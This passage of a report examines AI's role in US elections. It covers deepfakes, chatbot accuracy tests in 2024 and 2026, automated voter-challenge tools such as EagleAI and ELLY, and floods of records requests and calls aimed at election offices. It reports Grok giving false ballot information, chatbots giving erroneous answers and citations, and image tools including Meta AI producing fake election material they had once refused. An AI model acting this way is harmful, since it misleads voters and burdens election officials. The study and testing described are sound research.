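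A chatbot can also mislead voters without anyone intending it. *Elon Musk's Grok Spreads False Election Information* (Clapman, 2024) describes how Grok wrongly told users that Harris couldn't replace Biden at the top of the ticket.

Foreign governments experimented with AI, including with deepfakes of Harris. But Microsoft found in August 2024 that many had returned to older methods, such as making simple edits and putting trusted logos on false information, according to the Atlantic Council (2024). Paul Barrett of New York University told Tuquero that generative AI "turned out not to be necessary to mislead voters." Trump, for instance, repeatedly claimed that illegal immigrants were coming to vote, and more than half of Americans told pollsters in October they were concerned about noncitizens voting.

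The "liar's dividend" did appear. Trump falsely said a crowd at a Harris rally was AI-generated. Mark Robinson, the Republican candidate for governor of North Carolina, blamed AI when CNN reported on offensive comments he had made on a pornography forum.

### Explaining a quiet year

In February 2025, Panditharatne and colleagues wrote that it would be "a stretch to claim that AI transformed U.S. elections," though they thought its use in 2024 offered clues about the future. In March, the Brennan Center's *Gauging the AI Threat to Free and Fair Elections* agreed that the worst had not happened and found no measurable effect on any result. It also said that misuse of AI was "eroding public trust in elections," but offered no evidence that this was already happening. R Street reported that 88 percent of voters thought the 2024 election was well run, up from 59 percent in 2020. Most of that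 increase came from Republicans, whose candidate had won, so it doesn't show that AI fakes were harmless.

R Street gave three reasons for the small effect: the public expected deepfakes, the fakes were still detectable, and Trump won clearly enough to leave little room for lies about the count. If the first reason is right, the warnings may have helped prevent the harm they described. The second is less reassuring for election offices, because R Street's examples were fakes involving Harris, Swift and the FBI, not a county clerk. The third was luck, and a close election would have been a harder test.

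Another possible explanation is that AI companies stopped some of the misuse. Frazier (2025), in *Why AI Did Not Upend the Super Year of Elections*, credited companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI with monitoring their models and sending voters to reliable sources. OpenAI and Meta said their tools had refused hundreds of thousands of requests for images of the candidates. Many of those requests may have been for jokes, since most of the deepfakes in the Purdue database were satire.

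Frazier relied largely on the companies' own reports, which can't cover downloaded models. He also warned that new leaders might drop these voluntary measures. Something like this may already have happened. In August 2026, Norden told Hendrix that the website for the industry's 2024 election agreement seemed to have disappeared and that he had seen no recent reporting on whether companies were keeping their promises.

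Brennen, Sanderson and de la Puerta (2025), in *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections*, thought it was too early to explain that impact. They spent months building an archive of AI in political communications and found only 71 examples. Meta and Google label some AI-generated ads, but researchers couldn't search by label and had to check the ads by hand. Brennen and colleagues therefore objected both to the early panic and to the later claim that AI hadn't mattered.

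Their caution applies most to small or private deceptions. Researchers could easily miss a false list of drop boxes in a WhatsApp group, because nobody outside the group can read it. They would be less likely to miss a fake that sent thousands of people to the wrong polling place, since many of those people would complain. The evidence is therefore good enough to rule out a very large, successful attack of that kind, but it doesn't rule out many small ones.

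### Can voters still spot a fake?

In 2024, Harris and colleagues told election officials to look for lips out of sync with the words, strange shadows, overly smooth skin and a head that never turns. In audio, they suggested listening for robotic speech and a wavering sound like a bad phone connection. They also recommended detection software, but warned that it wasn't completely reliable.

This advice depended on flaws that developers were trying to fix. Two years later, Norden told Hendrix that the text in fake images, once a possible giveaway, had become "super convincing." Biometric Update's *AI fakery is turning fear into a voter suppression tool* cites Pew Research Center surveys in which most Americans had heard of AI-generated images and videos but far fewer felt confident identifying them. The old checklist could now do harm, because a voter who checks a fake and finds no flaws may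 trust it more.

The Center's newer advice is to check where a claim comes from. Norden suggested that voters pause before sharing a claim, look for it on an election office's website or a fact-checking site, and be wary of scandals that surface just before an election. This advice will still work when fakes become perfect, but following it takes more effort than looking at a picture, and a small office may be slow to post a correction.

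### Chatbots and the 2026 midterms

From February to August 2026, the Brennan Center tested how chatbots handle false election claims and whether AI tools would make fake evidence for them. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that all six chatbots consistently rejected election conspiracy theories, even when the researchers pressed them. This surprised Norden, who had expected them to agree with users too readily. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, similarly found that no model endorsed misleading claims more than 4 percent of the time.

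The details were less reliable. A third of the responses in the Center's study contained a factual error, and a third had broken links or misleading citations. Some links failed because the Trump administration had removed the government pages. In a separate study that Bode and Groome describe, Kevin Greene of Princeton University found that most answers about voting procedures and eligibility were accurate 92 to 95 percent of the time, with lower accuracy in Spanish. Even a small error rate matters for questions about where to vote. But only 8 percent of US adults told Pew that they had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election.

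Every image, audio and video tool the Center tested produced some convincing false election content. Most chatbots failed to recognize AI-generated images, including ones they had made. Norden said that Gemini improved after California's law took effect because it began checking the data hidden in images. *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that most others still weren't doing so in October. Companies can also meet the law's requirements with data that only their own tools can read, which makes it much less useful to a voter who doesn't know where an image came from.

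The Center repeated its image tests that month. Ahmed and Doyle (2026), in *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever*, found real safety improvements at OpenAI but at none of the other companies behind the six generators. ChatGPT now answered the requests with cartoons. Gemini had stopped adding a visible watermark, and Meta AI produced a fake executive order on mail voting that it had refused to make in April.

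These tests show what the tools could do, not how often people used them to deceive voters. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, had found 32 false claims about the midterms by October 26. They appeared 432 times across 12 platforms, according to EconoTimes' *Brennan Center Finds Only One Company Improved Election Safeguards* (2026). NewsGuard didn't say that all of them involved AI, so the total doesn't measure how common AI fakes were. Claims of fraud could also spread without fake video. After the polls opened, DiMolfetta reported that ordinary voting glitches were fueling them.

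## Mass voter challenges, records requests and harassment of election offices

People who believe claims of fraud often file voter challenges and records requests or phone the election office, and the staff have to deal with each one. The Brennan Center warned that AI could multiply this work until an office had no time to run an election, even if nobody hacked a computer or fooled a voter. Its *Mass Purges Are New Voter Suppression* compares mass challenges to a denial-of-service attack, which sends a website so much traffic that it stops working.

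### Challenges before EagleAI

A 2021 Georgia law lets any voter challenge an unlimited number of others in the same county. Before the 2022 election, a handful of activists there challenged close to 100,000 registrations, according to the Brennan Center's April 2024 brief. One of them filed over 31,500 challenges, ProPublica reported, in batches that grew from 507 names in April to nearly 15,800 in October. True the Vote, a Texas group, had challenged 364,000 voters before Georgia's two US Senate runoffs in 2021, according to the Associated Press' *Republicans challenge more than 63,000 voters in Georgia, but few removed*.

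Activists in 2022 based their challenges on simple comparisons between the voter rolls and other lists, such as the Postal Service's record of address changes. Checking the challenges took far more work than filing them. In Gwinnett County that year, one group's 37,000 challenges occupied five to ten experienced employees "all day, every day, six days a week," according to Ms. Magazine's *A Jim Crow-Era Voter Suppression Tool Is Back* (2026), a reprint of a Brennan Center commentary. The county removed no ineligible voters as a result.

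### How EagleAI works

Rick Richards, a retired doctor from Augusta, Georgia, created EagleAI. Cleta Mitchell, a lawyer who had helped Donald Trump try to overturn the 2020 result, promoted it to activists through her Election Integrity Network. The software works roughly like this:

1. It loads a state's voter roll, including names and addresses.
2. It compares the roll with address changes, obituaries, property records, land-use codes, business addresses, prison data and other lists.
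3. It flags voters who seem to have died or moved, or who seem to be registered somewhere that isn't a home.
4. The activist chooses whom to challenge, and the software fills in the state's form after a few clicks.

EagleAI can also store completed forms so that activists can file them on the last permitted day, which leaves officials little time to check them.

The Brennan Center's *Four New Initiatives Driving Mass Voter Challenges* (2024) explains several ways such matches go wrong. Campaign Legal Center's *ELLY and Psephos* (2026) adds examples from ELLY, a newer version of the tool.

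| Data | What a match suggests | Why it may be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Address changes | The voter moved away | The move was temporary, or someone else in the household moved |
| Obituaries | The voter died | The dead person had the same name, or the obituary is fake |
| Land-use codes | The address isn't a home | The data lists apartments as commercial and mobile home parks as agricultural |

Many of these errors occur because public data lacks the details that distinguish two people with the same name, such as full birth dates and Social Security numbers. States that belong to the Electronic Registration Information Center (ERIC) share encrypted Social Security numbers for this purpose. Richards has acknowledged that ERIC's sources are more reliable than his. Georgia has roughly 8 million registrations, so wrongly flagging even one voter in 200 would produce 40,000 false leads.

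Even a correct match also doesn't necessarily justify removing a voter. The Associated Press found that most of the Georgia voters whom activists challenged in 2024 appeared to have moved. But under federal law, officials who suspect that someone has moved must send a notice and then usually wait through two federal general elections before removing the person. Activists argue that the waiting period doesn't apply to challenges, but many county boards disagree. Activists also argue that outdated registrations invite fraud, though an outdated registration produces an illegal vote only if someone uses it.

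### How much of it is AI

EagleAI's makers advertised "the use of AI" and "multi-tiered algorithms." The Brennan Center's April 2024 brief cautiously called EagleAI "seemingly an AI algorithm-driven tool," and by July the Center was reporting that Richards had made conflicting statements about whether it used AI.

The steps above don't require generative AI, since ordinary database software can compare lists and fill in forms. Activists were already making similar comparisons in 2022. EagleAI therefore illustrates little about what chatbots and voice clones changed, but it does show how automation can make one person's suspicions look technically authoritative. Mike Coan, executive director of Georgia's State Election Board, told the board that challengers had "technology that is far superior" and that counties should listen to them. Blake Evans, the state's elections director, told NBC News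 that EagleAI offered "zero additional value" to Georgia's existing procedures, according to the watchdog group American Oversight.

### The challenges of 2024

The largest counts for 2024 combine challenges from every tool, so they don't show how many came from EagleAI. Colorado Newsline's *Brennan Center report predicts mass voter challenges likely in midterm elections* describes the broadest count, which the Center compiled from records requests to 42 state and local bodies, court filings and other sources. The Associated Press surveyed 45 Georgia counties, and The Atlanta Journal-Constitution collected data from four counties in metro Atlanta. Niesse (2024) reported on a smaller batch of challenges that came from EagleAI.

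| Where and when | Challenges | Successful |
|---|---|---|
| States the Brennan Center studied, 2024 | At least 185,232 | At least 5,477 |
| 45 Georgia counties, July to October | More than 63,000 | Fewer than 800 |
| Four metro Atlanta counties, July to September | More than 45,000 | Fewer than 50 |
| Forsyth County, Georgia, June (EagleAI only) | 742 | None |

"Successful" includes cases in which officials marked a voter's registration for further checks without removing it. The Center's total is probably too low because some offices refused to provide records or sent incomplete ones.

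Georgia accounted for roughly 90,000 challenges, nearly half of the Center's total. That is about the same as the number before EagleAI existed, and far below True the Vote's 364,000. The Center had warned that such tools "may significantly increase" the number of challenges. Different counting methods could hide a modest increase, but Georgia clearly didn't have a large one. Filing challenges was already easy enough for a few determined people to overwhelm a county.

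Mass challenges often relied on old data. Protect Democracy's *Analyzing mass voter challenges in 2024* examined about 35,000 challenges in six states and found that officials had already marked more than half of the challenged voters as inactive. Another 435 were already off the rolls when they were challenged. Only 34 challenges concerned citizenship, although it was a prominent issue in the campaign. Officials later removed about 15 percent of the challenged voters, mostly in Florida, but routine maintenance may account for many of those removals.

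The challenges did harm even though few succeeded. Staff had to process them, and some eligible voters in recent elections learned only after the deadline to register again that they had lost their registration. EagleAI's users challenged a military veteran who had registered at his barber shop while homeless. In Bryan County, Georgia, a room full of voters came to a hearing to defend their registrations, but the person who had challenged them didn't appear.

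### The county that almost used EagleAI

The Center also worried that counties would use EagleAI to judge challenges that activists had made with EagleAI. Officials could then accept a false match because they would be looking at the same faulty data as the challenger.

Columbia County, Georgia, where Richards lives, came closest to using the tool. Its election board signed a contract, but elections supervisor Nancy Gay said in May 2024 that Richards hadn't signed and returned it, according to The Current's *New software is designed to challenge voter rolls* (2024). Campaign Legal Center says he never signed it, after the center and American Oversight complained that the low price would violate Georgia's ban on private funding for election offices. In 404 Media's *Inside the Plan to Use AI to Purge Voter Rolls*, Gay instead said the county ran out of time for training. The county never used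 the tool to assess challenges in that election, and it threw out a list of 1,550 names because of "faulty or outdated information."

Florida took the tool's results more seriously. Its director of elections told county supervisors to pay attention to an EagleAI list of 10,000 names from "a concerned citizen," according to OPB's *A data tool being used to challenge voter registrations* (2024).

### Limits on challenges

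In April 2024, the Center proposed that states accept private challenges only from people with firsthand knowledge of a voter's situation, which would exclude automated matching. It also proposed banning bots from submitting challenges and requiring staff to review every removal AI suggested.

The firsthand-knowledge rule is the most useful of these because it avoids any argument about whether a tool counts as AI. It would also still work as the technology improves. On the day Forsyth County rejected the 742 EagleAI challenges, it upheld 45 others that came with more evidence, including screenshots of government websites. Today's AI agents could probably collect such screenshots for hundreds of voters. That might make challenges more accurate, but it would also make them much harder for a small office to dismiss.

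A Georgia law that took effect in July 2024 listed grounds for upholding a voter challenge, such as evidence that the voter had died or registered elsewhere. Cobb County tried to discourage mass challenges by charging challengers for the cost of notifying voters.

Activists can also avoid the formal process, and limits on formal challenges wouldn't prevent this. In a March 2026 presentation, Richards advised activists to bring "friendly" officials coffee, donuts and "about 50 cases," and to file challenges only if officials failed to act.

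By then, Richards was promoting ELLY to counties and activists, while his son led Psephos, a related product for states. In *Georgia election board promotes new voter-roll tool ahead of midterms*, Groves (2026) reported that an investigator for the State Election Board had sent Chatham County about 220 names from ELLY with the instruction "PLEASE INVESTIGATE ALL." Cherokee County's elections director, Anne Dover, tested the tool, and it flagged her husband as possibly voting twice and a board member's living wife as possibly dead. Richards accepted that ELLY produced false matches but said that it "surfaces discrepancies" and leaves decisions to officials. That description is fair, but it means that officials do most of the work.

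After the November 2026 midterms, a member of Forsyth County's election board used ELLY's data to challenge dozens of ballots, including four from supposedly dead voters. *A Tool Built by Election Deniers Said These Voters Were Dead* (Clark, Blau and Harris, 2026) found that all four were alive, and the board rejected the challenges to their ballots.

### Records requests that all look different

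Records requests are a better test of the warning about generative AI, because a language model can easily write so many versions of one request that offices can't answer them all with a shared reply. Mark Earley, the elections supervisor in Leon County, Florida, told the Center he feared AI would worsen the existing problem of frivolous requests.

The Brennan Center's 2023 brief also warned that forgers could doctor the records election offices release in response to requests. A forger could keep the watermark on a genuine certificate of presidential electors but change the names, or alter real footage of election workers to make them appear to be destroying ballots.

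The main defense against a flood of requests is a CAPTCHA, a website test meant to tell people from bots. The Center admitted that generative AI is "increasingly able to defeat" these tests but thought anything that might reduce the flood was worthwhile. A CAPTCHA also doesn't stop someone from asking a chatbot for 50 requests and submitting them by hand. Making the test harder would mostly shut out people with disabilities or poor internet connections, whom the Center wanted offices to accommodate.

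The Center also suggested requiring a real person to file each request, although the office would still have to answer that person. Harris and colleagues recommended letting people find records themselves where possible. This seems more promising because the office does the work once. Offices could also use AI to group similar requests, but only 16 percent of local officials in the Brennan Center's 2026 survey used AI at work, most often for social media posts and graphics.

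To expose forgeries, the Center proposed that offices post an unaltered copy of every record they release. Small offices may not have time for this, so states could run a central collection, as Hawaii already does. Offices could also publish a cryptographic hash, a short code that is calculated from a file and changes if the file is edited. But voters who don't know what a hash is may not find it convincing. Neither method helps much against an invented image, like the fake crime photographs in the Arizona exercise, because there is no original to compare it with.

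In their summary of 2024, Panditharatne and colleagues mentioned activists' use of AI to support voter suppression, but not AI-written records requests. Such requests would be difficult to identify because one written by a chatbot can look just like one from a curious resident. Election offices generally have to answer both.

### Jammed phones and calls for armed protest

In August 2023, the talk show host Charlie Kirk urged people to "break the phone lines" of New Hampshire's secretary of state over a false rumor that Trump would be kept off the primary ballot. The office then received hundreds of calls. In the planner's scenario, AI makes the calls, and only long pauses and oddly pronounced street names make the staff suspicious. Developers have probably fixed many of those flaws since 2024.

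Harris and colleagues advised offices to keep internal phone numbers separate from public ones, so that staff can still reach each other and the emergency services. They also suggested logging calls to spot patterns, asking the phone company to prioritize local area codes, and directing voters to the website. Separate numbers don't help voters who can't get through. Prioritizing local area codes may block students and new residents with out-of-state numbers, and attackers can fake local numbers.

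In the planner's armed-protest scenario, some of the accounts behind the posts are new and use AI-generated pictures. The planner recommends giving police the locations and hours of all election facilities and agreeing on a response in advance. It also suggests asking CISA to assess the buildings' security. That advice became less useful when the agency cut its election services.

An agreement with police is sensible whether or not AI is involved, because officers can't wait to find out if the accounts are real. But this means a few fake posts can tie up officers. A visible police presence may also frighten some voters, especially where rumors of immigration arrests are circulating.

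### Threats and harassment

In the Center's 2026 survey, 32 percent of local officials said they had experienced threats, harassment or abuse because of their job. The figure covers everything from death threats to insulting comments, which the Center counts as abuse. Just over half worried about their colleagues' safety, and 23 percent feared being assaulted at home or at work.

Officials who had received threats most often received them in person or by phone. AI can't make threats in person, and people don't need it to make them by phone. Still, 63 percent of officials worried that AI would make their job harder or more dangerous. That figure doesn't show how many had experienced such problems, and the Center's own warnings may have contributed to the worry. In the 2025 survey of 858 officials, 46 percent asked for government guidance on using AI, up from 31 percent of the 735 surveyed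 in 2024.

The bomb threats of 2024 show how little technology an attacker needs to disrupt an election. One person can email a one-sentence bomb threat to hundreds of addresses without AI. Using AI to write a better threat would add little, because officials have to take even a crude one seriously while people are voting.
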